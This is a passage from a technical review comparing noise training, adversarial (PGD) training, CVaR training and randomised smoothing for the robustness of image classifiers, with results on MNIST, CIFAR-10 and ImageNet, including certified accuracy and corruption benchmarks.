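CVaR is never below u*. CVaR equals the noise objective when ρ is 1 and approaches the worst-case objective as ρ approaches zero. In the earlier example, where the loss is 10 on a thousandth of the box and 0.01 elsewhere, CVaR with ρ at 0.01 is about 1, because the damaging perturbations make up a tenth of the worst 1%.

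The algorithm estimates this by sampling. For each image in a batch, it goes through these steps:

1. Draw M random perturbations and compute the loss on each.
2. Adjust the threshold α. If more than a fraction ρ of the draws have a loss above α, raise it; if fewer do, lower it. Repeat with fresh draws for a fixed number of rounds.
3. Update the network's weights using only the draws whose loss exceeds α.

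The inner problem is now a convex search for one number, α, whatever the network. PGD has to search over 3,072 values, and its problem has many local maxima. But CVaR training never uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so it samples a damaging perturbation only by chance. In the example above, all 20 random draws would miss the damaging region 98% of the time. This is probably why the method does so well against random noise and so badly against PGD.

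Robey and colleagues found that lowering ρ reduced clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy, as the theory predicts. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, CVaR training reached 26.03% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5.23% for noise training and 94.45% for PGD training. PGD training sacrificed almost no clean accuracy or probabilistic robustness there. Its network had 99.16% clean accuracy and correctly classified at least 99% of perturbations for 98.34% of images, compared with 98.54% of images for CVaR training. The case for settling for probabilistic robustness is therefore much stronger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

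The results also depend on the tolerance, which is the permitted share of failures. On CIFAR-10, lowering it from 10% to 1% reduced the proportion of images that passed by 0.9 points for PGD training, 2.9 for CVaR training and 7.2 for noise training. At zero tolerance, PGD training is ahead by more than 46 points. PGD training must therefore overtake CVaR training at some tolerance below 1%, but 100 or even 1,000 random draws per image may be too few to find that tolerance.

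### Why the cost in accuracy can vanish

Robey and colleagues also proved that, in a simple setting, a classifier in high dimensions can be robust to most perturbations with almost no loss of accuracy. The inputs come from two classes, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The class means are μ and −μ, and the standard deviation is 1 in every direction. The classifier is linear, and perturbations come uniformly from an ℓ2 ball whose radius ε is less than the length of μ.

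One measure of robustness is the share of inputs on which more than a fraction ρ of perturbations cause an error. If ρ is zero, the difference between the lowest possible value of this share and the lowest possible error on clean inputs does not shrink as the dimension d grows. If ρ is any fixed positive number up to one half, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d.

To see why, picture the ball of perturbations around one input. The decision boundary cuts off a cap of the ball, and the perturbations in that cap cause errors. Let v be the distance from the centre of the ball to a cap that holds exactly a fraction ρ of its volume. An input passes the test if it lies at least v from the boundary, on the correct side. For the worst case, v equals ε. In high dimensions, however, nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to any plane through its centre, so a cap has to begin near the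 centre to hold even a small share:

$$v\approx\frac{z_\rho\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}$$

Here z_ρ is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability ρ, so z_ρ is 2.33 when ρ is 1%. With 3,072 inputs, v is about 4% of ε for a tolerance of 1%, and only about 9% for a tolerance of one in a million.

Suppose that μ has length 2, ε is 1 and the two classes are equally common. The best possible clean error is then 2.3%. With a tolerance of 1%, 2.5% of inputs fail, while under worst-case perturbations 15.9% fail. The same classifier is optimal for all three measures, so the gap between 15.9% and 2.5% comes entirely from the easier test. The theorem shows that a linear classifier can easily withstand most perturbations in high dimensions, for the same geometric reason that random noise misses the worst case. It does not show that CVaR training will find a better neural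 network.

A second theorem concerns the number of training examples. For any small tolerance ρ₀, Robey and colleagues constructed a class of models for which worst-case learning needs a number of examples proportional to log(1/ρ₀), while learning at tolerance ρ₀ needs only a constant number, as ordinary learning does. Because they built the class around the chosen ρ₀, the theorem shows that such a gap can exist but gives little evidence of how common such gaps are.

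### From the average to the maximum

Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, connected the two objectives in another way in 2021. They measured the loss around each input by its q-norm:

$$\|L\|_q=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

With q = 1, the q-norm of the loss is the average loss under noise. A higher q gives more weight to large losses, and as q goes to infinity the norm approaches the maximum loss. This q is unrelated to the norm that limits the size of a perturbation. For the loss that is 10 on a thousandth of the box and 0.01 elsewhere, the q-norm is 0.02 at q = 1, about 5 at q = 10 and about 9.3 at q = 100.

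One can estimate the q-norm by drawing random perturbations, raising their losses to the power q, averaging the results and taking the qth root. This works for small q, but for large q a few rare perturbations account for almost the entire average, and the sample may contain none of them. In the example, 500 draws have a 61% chance of missing the damaging region, and the estimate is then 0.01 for every q.

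Rice and colleagues instead use path sampling, which moves gradually from ordinary noise to damaging perturbations. Let p_t be the distribution that favours each perturbation in proportion to its loss raised to the power t. At t = 0 this is plain noise, and as t rises it concentrates where the loss is high. The q-norm then satisfies

$$\log\|L\|_q=\frac{1}{q}\int_0^q \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_t}\big[\log L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]\,dt$$

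One can therefore raise t in small steps from 0 to q, draw a perturbation at each step starting from the previous one, and take the geometric mean of the losses. Rice and colleagues draw from p_t with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that follows the gradient while adding randomness. Their sampler thus reaches the high losses by using the gradient, as PGD does.

They applied both estimators to CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 (close to 8/255). Plain sampling used 500 draws, and path sampling used 50 draws with ten gradient steps each. The last column gives the loss under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

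| Training | Average loss (q = 1) | q = 100, plain sampling | q = 100, path sampling | q = 1,000, path sampling | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 1.153 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Noise | 0.405 | 0.717 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| PGD | 0.733 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The noise-trained network had the lowest average loss, but its loss under attack was ten times that of the PGD-trained network. Noise training was still better at q = 10, but PGD training was better by q = 100. With plain sampling, the noise-trained network still appeared slightly better at q = 100, although path sampling put its loss at twice that of the PGD-trained network. Someone who tested both networks only with random perturbations could easily pick the wrong one.

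Plain sampling did much better when Rice and colleagues replaced pixel changes with flips, small rotations, rescaling and cropping, which together have only a few parameters. For the ordinary network at q = 1,000, its estimate was 69% of the highest loss they found, compared with 7% of the loss under attack for pixel changes. This fits the earlier finding that a few random draws can work well for the inner maximisation over rotations and translations.

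Rice and colleagues also tried the q-norm as a training objective. On MNIST, with q = 1,000 and equal numbers of iterations, the loss under attack was 1.65 after training with path sampling and 3.49 with plain sampling, compared with 7.36 after noise training and 0.27 after PGD training. The intermediate objective gave intermediate robustness, but only path sampling made good use of a large q. Path sampling needs many samples for each image, which Rice and colleagues found a serious obstacle on CIFAR-10. When Robey and colleagues ran the method on CIFAR-10, the network had 85.07% clean accuracy and 3.24% accuracy under PGD. For 74.76% of images, it classified at least 99% of perturbations correctly, a smaller share of images than after ordinary training.

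### Does adversarial training also win under random noise?

PRBench reports that methods based on random sampling do worse than adversarial training even on probabilistic robustness. This seems to contradict Robey and colleagues, whose sampling method beat PGD training by six points. Most of the conflict arises because the two papers count different images.

PRBench scores a network only on the images it classifies correctly without noise, so errors on clean images don't lower the score. Robey and colleagues score the network on the whole test set. Multiplying the PRBench score by clean accuracy closely approximates the score over all test images. The figures below are for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with random perturbations of up to 0.03.

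| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Right on at least 99% of perturbations, among images correct when clean | The same, among all images | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 89.82% | about 85.2% | 3 |
| Noise | 94.17% | 0% | 94.90% | about 89.4% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0% | 92.56% | about 83.2% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | about 82.2% | 30 |

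PGD training ranks first under the PRBench rule but last when all images are counted. The same reversal occurs in the results of Robey and colleagues, where dividing the scores by clean accuracy puts PGD training at 97.6% and CVaR training at 94.4%. Over all images, PGD training scores about 82% in both papers.

Zhang and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that a network should get no credit for being "robustly wrong", or consistently wrong about an image. But Robey and colleagues' score requires the prediction to match the true label, so such an image already counts as a failure. Both rules are reasonable. The PRBench score measures how many new errors the noise adds. The share of all images is more useful to someone who needs correct answers from a noisy camera, and noise training is best on that measure at this noise level.

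The papers disagree about plain noise training. Robey and colleagues found that it did no better than ordinary training, at 79.2% of all images, and that CVaR training did far better. In PRBench, noise training gained about four points over ordinary training and beat CVaR training by six. Differences in networks and training settings may explain the disagreement, but present evidence gives little reason to prefer CVaR training. Robey and colleagues also report that CVaR training needs much less computation than adversarial training, whereas in PRBench it took twice as long per epoch. The amount of computation depends heavily on the number of random draws per image.

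PGD training has a clearer advantage when the noise is much larger than the perturbations used in training. The table below shows average accuracy over all images under uniform noise, again calculated by multiplying the PRBench scores by clean accuracy.

| Largest change per pixel | Noise training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 93.3% | 83.5% |
| 0.08 | 85.6% | 82.1% |
| 0.10 | 77.5% | 81.0% |
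| 0.12 | 66.4% | 79.5% |

The PGD-trained network loses only four points between the first row and the last. The linear arithmetic would suggest this, since a network that withstands every perturbation of a given size should barely react to noise several times larger. Training on larger noise is another way to gain robustness to noise. PRBench includes a network trained on Gaussian noise, which reduced every tested network's accuracy more than uniform noise of the same nominal size. This network had a clean accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of about 79.6% under uniform noise of 0.12, the latter level with PGD training.

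AT-PR, another method in PRBench, runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it. On the measures in the first PRBench table, it had 86.35% clean accuracy and 44.01% accuracy under AutoAttack, and it classified about 84.8% of all images correctly on at least 99% of perturbations. It was slightly better than PGD training on two of these three measures, but each epoch took 160 seconds, more than five times as long as with PGD training.

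Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, combine random sampling with gradients. Their theory begins with a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. They write it in terms of the divergence between two probability distributions, but most of the terms cancel, which leaves

$$\text{probabilistic robustness}\;\ge\;1-\frac{c\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]}{\gamma}$$

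where r is Gaussian noise, c is a positive constant and γ is the smallest value of cL at which the classifier makes an error. With γ held fixed, the way to raise this bound is to lower the average loss under noise, which is exactly what noise training does.

The algorithm used in practice is different. It creates one perturbation per image by alternating gradient steps with fresh random noise, then gives slightly less weight to images with a high loss. At the suggested setting, a difference of 10 in the loss changes the weight by only about 1%, so the procedure is close to ordinary adversarial training with a noisy inner solver. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it achieved 80.62% probabilistic robustness at the largest noise level, compared with 77.03% for PGD training, but its accuracy under a PGD attack was 32.53%, compared with 45.80%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, probabilistic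 robustness rose more, from 46.90% to 59.78%, and accuracy under attack fell from 22.48% to 17.50%.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir did not include a noise-trained network, although their bound suggests one as the natural comparison. Their results show that giving up some worst-case robustness can increase robustness to noise, but not whether the gradient steps were needed for that gain. The newer work confirms the older result for worst-case robustness, since noise training and CVaR training both scored zero under AutoAttack in PRBench.

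### Noise inside the network

Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023), in *May the Noise be with you*, claim the opposite, that training with noise can give "empirically similar robustness to adversarial training". They add the noise to the output of the network's first layer instead of to the image. They then calculate how its mean and variance pass through the later layers, instead of drawing samples. The training loss combines the squared error of the average outputs with a term that rewards a high probability that the noisy score for the correct class exceeds the score for each other class. After training, they remove the noise and use the network as an ordinary classifier.

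They tested small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with FGSM and PGD. Accuracy under attack rose with the amount of noise in training and was higher than for an undefended network. However, their robustness results do not include an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training appears only in a plot of clean accuracy, which falls for both methods as the noise or the perturbation budget grows. This similarity in clean accuracy does not establish that the two methods give similar robustness.

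PGD and FGSM are also too narrow a test for this kind of claim. The CVaR-trained network in PRBench had zero accuracy under AutoAttack and under the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which typically works on the gap between the network's raw scores. Yet its accuracy under PGD, 41.79% with ten steps and 33.45% with twenty, could make it seem fairly robust. The difference suggests gradient masking. Arous and colleagues report no result for AutoAttack or C&W, so their evidence cannot rule it out.

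Their derivation gives another reason for doubt, because in its forward-pass formulas the variance of the output depends only on the noise added at the first layer. In a real network, each layer's weights also stretch or shrink the noise. If the calculation leaves this out, the second part of the loss rewards a wide gap between the average scores but not lower sensitivity to noise. Their gradient formula for the last layer does include the weights' effect, so it is unclear how far the omission affected the trained networks.

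Arous and colleagues also used their formulas to attack a digit classifier that keeps adding noise when it classifies. An attacker who knew the noise level needed only one gradient step. At the lower of the two noise levels they tried, the network was almost as vulnerable as an unprotected one.

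## Can noise give a worst-case guarantee when predictions are averaged over it?

Noise-trained networks fail against an attacker when they classify each image once. If the same network instead classifies many noisy copies of the image and the most common answer wins, the result can carry a mathematical guarantee. This method is called randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest guarantee that Gaussian noise allows without assumptions about the network. The method has three steps:

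1. Train a network, the base classifier f, on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value.
2. At test time, make many copies of the image, add fresh noise with the same σ to each, and classify them all.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

The smoothed classifier g is the one that would result from infinitely many copies:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big]$$

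Its answer stays the same under every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here p_A is the winning class's share of the votes and p_B is the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. The radius R is therefore large when the noise is large and the vote is still lopsided.

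For example, suppose σ is 0.5, pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the vote splits 90% to 10%. Then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64, which is more than the common CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. With a 99% majority, R would be 1.16.

To see why this works, suppose that there are only two classes. An attacker who moves the image by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier, among all those with a vote share of p_A at x, would lose the most votes. It is one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, and its share falls to

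$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can cut the majority from 90% to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.64 can cut it to 50% at worst, whatever the base classifier.

### Why this does not contradict the failure of noise training

The guarantee applies to g, which takes a vote over f's predictions on noisy copies of the image, but not to f itself. Suppose an attacker finds a small region near the image where f is wrong, and only one noisy copy in a thousand lands in it. A single classification by f inside that region is wrong, but the region accounts for only 0.1% of g's votes.

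The noise is also much larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ at 0.5, it moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 28, which is 43 times the certified radius in the example. Random noise of that size can move an image across a nearby flat boundary. The noise has standard deviation σ along any single direction, so the share of noisy copies that cross the boundary shows how far away the boundary is. For a two-class linear classifier, smoothing changes no predictions and R is exactly the distance to the boundary.

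Voting provides little guarantee for a network that has never trained on noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 results for a version with Laplace noise, which gives guarantees in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values). At a radius of 0.5, 10.6% of images were certified after ordinary training, about the same as guessing among ten classes, and 55.7% after noise training.

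Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, also found that smoothing fails without noise training. More surprisingly, they report that noise training without voting gave comparable accuracy under attack, especially at low noise levels. This is weak evidence that voting is unnecessary, because smoothing gives little protection at low noise levels and they attacked the unsmoothed networks only with PGD, which can make a network look more robust than it is.

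### The cost in samples and accuracy

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% probability. They then set p_B to one minus that bound. If 90% of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is 89.7% and the certified radius in the example is 0.63. If 90 of only 100 copies agreed, the bound would be 77.5% and the radius 0.38.

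Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only 3.8σ, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) notes that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at 110 seconds each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

A prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies. With 100 copies, each prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, and the classifier was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. However, an attacker can exploit the abstentions, because a perturbation slightly shorter than R may make the top two classes almost equally probable.

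Larger noise also hides more of the image. The table shows CIFAR-10 results from Cohen and colleagues. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
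| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros follow from the limit of 3.8σ. Certifying a radius of 1.5 on even 14% of images required noise that reduced clean accuracy to 47%. However, a better attack cannot lower these figures, because certified accuracy, unlike accuracy under a particular attack, is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, apart from the 0.1% chance of error on each certificate.

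### Adding the inner search

Noise training teaches the base classifier to be right on noisy copies of the original image, but the certificate requires a large majority, which noise training does not directly maximise. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, therefore brought back the inner maximisation and aimed it at the smoothed classifier:

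$$\hat x=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[F_y(x'+\eta)\big]$$

F_y is the base network's probability for the correct class. The average is inside the logarithm, so the search lowers the average probability. Cohen and colleagues had tried averaging the losses instead, and their attack was ineffective. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.001 on another, the average probability is 0.45, which gives a loss of 0.8. The average of the two losses is 3.5, almost all of it from the second copy. An attack on the average loss can therefore raise it a lot by making the network very wrong on a few copies, without changing the outcome of the vote.

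For each training image, Salman and colleagues draw between one and eight noise samples, use them to estimate the gradient of this objective, and take up to ten gradient steps. They then add the same noise samples to the resulting adversarial example and train on the noisy copies. The certificate is the same as before, so any gain comes from a better base classifier. The next table shows the best certified accuracy at each radius.

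| ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10, noise alone | CIFAR-10, noise and search | ImageNet, noise alone | ImageNet, noise and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 49% | 56% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 37% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 19% | 28% |

The search adds 11 to 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 to 9 on ImageNet. Part of the CIFAR-10 gain may come from tuning, because Salman and colleagues chose the best of several hundred combinations of settings at each radius, but of only four noise levels for noise training. The search also helps when one network is compared with another. With σ at 0.5, one noise sample and two PGD steps, one of their networks had 68% clean accuracy, 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 26% at radius 1.0. The noise-trained network had 65%, 41% and 23%.

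A rough search for adversarial examples achieved most of the gain. With one noise sample and two steps, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53% at radius 0.5 and 35% at radius 1.0. Six steps gave 54% and 35%. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues always used one noise sample, with either one PGD step or two steps of a similar attack.

Where the search took place mattered more, because the search has to find perturbations that are still harmful after noise is added. When Salman and colleagues ran PGD on the clean image and added noise afterwards, certified accuracy was lower than when they searched around the noisy image with the same number of steps and a single noise sample. Ordinary PGD training without noise also did worse than their method.

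Larger search budgets raised certified accuracy at large radii but could greatly reduce clean accuracy. The two-step network that reached 35% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 had 47% clean accuracy, compared with 65% for noise training at the same σ.

### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Later work also improved the vote by removing the noise before classifying. Diffusion models, which are image generators that learn by removing noise, can denoise each noisy copy before it goes to an ordinary classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which lets the noise level vary between images, credits this approach with state-of-the-art results. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses it on ImageNet with a ready-made classifier that has 88.6% accuracy on unperturbed images.

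Training in this recipe uses noise, in the diffusion model, but no inner search. Its success shows that noise alone can give much better results than it did in 2019, but the newer systems also use far larger models, so the search may still be useful. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) combines noise with adversarial training. The diffusion model misestimates the noise it has to remove, so the cleaned images differ from those the classifier was trained on. An adversarial training objective aimed at this noise makes the classifier robust to the difference, and the method set new records for ℓ2 certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

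The Laplace-bridged method has much higher reported certified accuracy in the ℓ1 norm: 84.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3. Its certification is also reported to be almost ten times as fast. However, these figures depend on the linear approximation of the network around each image that the method uses to calculate the effect of noise, whereas the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any network.

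Lipschitz networks, the main rival to smoothing, use no random noise at test time. Their architecture limits how fast their outputs can change as the input changes, and this limit gives a certificate directly. Smoothing imposes a similar limit. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed class probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of input distance, whatever the base network.

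*LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz networks to a billion parameters and argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that smoothing was about 2,000 times slower per image than using the built-in Lipschitz limit of an image-segmentation network, because smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to give a better certificate.

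### Max-norm budgets and hard-to-fit data

Gaussian smoothing gives a guarantee in the ℓ2 norm, and the guaranteed radius is much smaller when converted to the ℓ∞ norm. A perturbation that changes each of d values by ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees only an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. At a radius of 1.75, certified accuracy was 10% with noise alone and 24% with the search. The PGD-trained network in PRBench kept 46% accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, but that accuracy is not guaranteed against other attacks.

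Smaller budgets are easier to certify. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, and 38.2% of ImageNet images at 1/255, compared with 28.6% for noise alone. But on ImageNet, where each image has 150,528 values, certifying a budget of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image received the same label, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

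Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution versions of the same image tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so doubling the width and height allows σ and the ℓ2 radius to double. But √d doubles too, so the ℓ∞ radius at best stays the same.

A better choice of noise is unlikely to remove the problem. Gao and colleagues cite a proof by Blum and colleagues that, for every ℓp norm with p > 2, including ℓ∞, the required noise overwhelms the useful information in high-dimensional images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still describes converting Gaussian ℓ2 guarantees as a state-of-the-art way to obtain ℓ∞ certificates.

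Noise also limits which training sets a classifier can fit. Gao and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which each training point spreads its label over its surroundings in proportion to the noise density, and the model assigns each location the label with the greatest total. They prove that this model can fit every labelling of the training points when the noise level is below a certain threshold, but not when it is above.

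Their example has nine points in a plane, one negative and eight positive, with noise spread evenly over a disc around each. With a radius of 1/8, no disc reaches another point, and all nine points keep their labels. With a radius of 2, the discs around three positive points reach the negative one, and its label changes to positive because they outnumber it.

To test the idea on real networks, Gao and colleagues gave the MNIST digits random labels. Without noise, the network memorised all the training labels, but its training accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased. Random labels are an extreme case because similar images often have different labels. In ordinary data, similar images usually share a label, and losing the ability to memorise exceptions can also reduce overfitting. When Gao and colleagues raised the noise on four ordinary image datasets, the gap between training and test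 accuracy shrank, but clean accuracy also fell.

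## Which helps more against blur, fog and other ordinary corruptions?

Nobody chooses ordinary corruptions such as blur, fog and compression artefacts to fool a particular network, so robustness to them is a different goal from worst-case robustness. The standard tests are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. Both tests apply 15 corruptions to ordinary test images, each at five severity levels. Three are kinds of noise, four are kinds of blur, and the rest imitate weather or digital faults, such as fog, low contrast and JPEG compression. The usual score is the average accuracy over all 75 combinations.

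The corrupted images are the same for every network, so the test needs no inner solver. Most of the corruptions are far larger than the usual perturbation budgets. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) measured how much each corruption changes CIFAR-10 images. The average ℓ2 distance ranged from 0.43 to 13, and only the mildest defocus blur stayed within the common budget of 0.5.

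### Errors in noise and the nearest adversarial example

Noise is the corruption with the clearest link to the worst case. As in randomised smoothing, the error rate μ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ gives the distance to a flat decision boundary:

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With σ at 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the clean image, while a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.5 away. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested whether neural networks follow this formula. For each image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. Noise training and adversarial training both increased the tolerable noise and the distance to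 the nearest error, but noise training had more effect on the tolerable noise and adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

Ford and colleagues also applied the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which does not require a flat boundary. If a classifier's error rate μ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For most noisy images to be more than 0.5 from any error when σ is 0.1, μ must be below about three in ten million.

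The theorem concerns worst-case perturbations of noisy images, so a network can still resist small perturbations of clean images but do badly in noise. For example, the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 78.2% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network appears to have learned to threshold the pixel values, which removes small ℓ∞ perturbations but does not help against larger noise.

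### Noise levels and budgets on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues found little difference between PGD training and training on random noise. Average accuracy was 76.3% for an ordinary network, 80.9% after PGD training with a budget of 8/255, and 81.2% after training on noise with σ drawn between 0 and 0.1. Noise training with σ drawn between 0 and 0.4 gave only 74.7%.

Kireev and colleagues then tuned the noise level and the budget for this test. The table gives their results for ResNet-18. The fourth column averages only the twelve non-noise corruptions, because a network trained on Gaussian noise has an advantage on the three noise corruptions.

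| Training | Noise level or ℓ2 budget | All 15 corruptions | Without noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 74.6% | 80.1% | 88.5% | 76.4% |
| Noise on every image | σ = 0.05 | 80.5% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 58.4% |
| Noise on half the images | σ = 0.1 | 85.0% | 83.9% | 78.7% | 66.3% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 83.4% | 83.8% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 61.5% | 50.5% |

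Training with noise on half the images does best overall, but its lead over adversarial training comes entirely from the noise corruptions, and the two methods are level on the other twelve. Both methods need the right setting. On those twelve corruptions, training with noise on every image does worse than ordinary training, and so does adversarial training at the common budget of 0.5.

The best budget for corruptions is therefore much smaller than those commonly used against attackers. The same holds in the ℓ∞ norm, where a budget of 1/255 gave 82.7% accuracy over all corruptions and 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly below ordinary training. Ford and colleagues had found a gain at 8/255, and Kireev and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to differences in the network and training settings. Kireev and colleagues chose their settings using the test corruptions, which could have inflated their results,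 but they arrived at the same adversarial budgets on CIFAR-10 when they used four other corruptions instead.

A weak inner solver is enough at these small budgets. Kireev and colleagues took a single gradient step at budgets below 8/255 and ten PGD steps at 8/255 and above.

Training with Gaussian noise on every image does poorly because, in high dimensions, the noise almost always has nearly the same length, about σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.05, that is 2.8. The network rarely trains on images with less noise, and its loss on them is higher than at the noise level it trained on. Kireev and colleagues call this σ-overfitting. Leaving half the training images clean reduces it. Adversarial training does not have this problem because the worst loss within the perturbation budget is never lower than the loss on the clean image, so reducing the worst loss also keeps the clean loss down.

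Penalising the size of the input gradient raised accuracy to only about 78%. For very small perturbations, both noise training and adversarial training amount to such a penalty, so their larger gains must come partly from effects that the small-perturbation theory omits.

### Tuned noise and learned noise on ImageNet

On larger photographs, noise training clearly does better than adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues tested both on 100 ImageNet classes. Average accuracy on corrupted images was 47.5% after ordinary training, 48.4% after adversarial training with the best of four ℓ2 budgets up to 0.2, and 55.2% after training with noise added to half the images at the best of seven levels up to 0.8. These averages include the noise corruptions.

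In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reported results on ImageNet-C with and without its noise corruptions. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half the images. The best noise level was about 0.5, half the range from black to white.

They also tried a compromise between noise and an inner search. A small second network turns Gaussian draws into noise of a fixed ℓ2 length, with each pixel's noise independent and from the same distribution. They alternated between training this network to maximise the classifier's average loss and training the classifier. The search finds one damaging distribution for all images, whereas PGD finds a separate perturbation for each image.

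| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| AugMix (mixtures of random image edits) | 48.3% | 50.4% |

Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy by about five points even on corruptions that are not noise. Training on learned noise instead added only 0.6 points on those corruptions, but it greatly increased tolerance for noise. The median length of Gaussian noise needed to change the network's answer was 39 after ordinary training, 75 after training on Gaussian noise and 137 after training on learned noise.

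The poor result for adversarial training is weak evidence of how well the method can do, because, as Kireev and colleagues point out, earlier comparisons used published robust networks without adjusting their perturbation budgets for corruptions. Against an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one 8-bit level, the adversarially trained network still reached 58.5% accuracy, compared with 28.1% for the network trained on Gaussian noise and 18.1% for the ordinary one.

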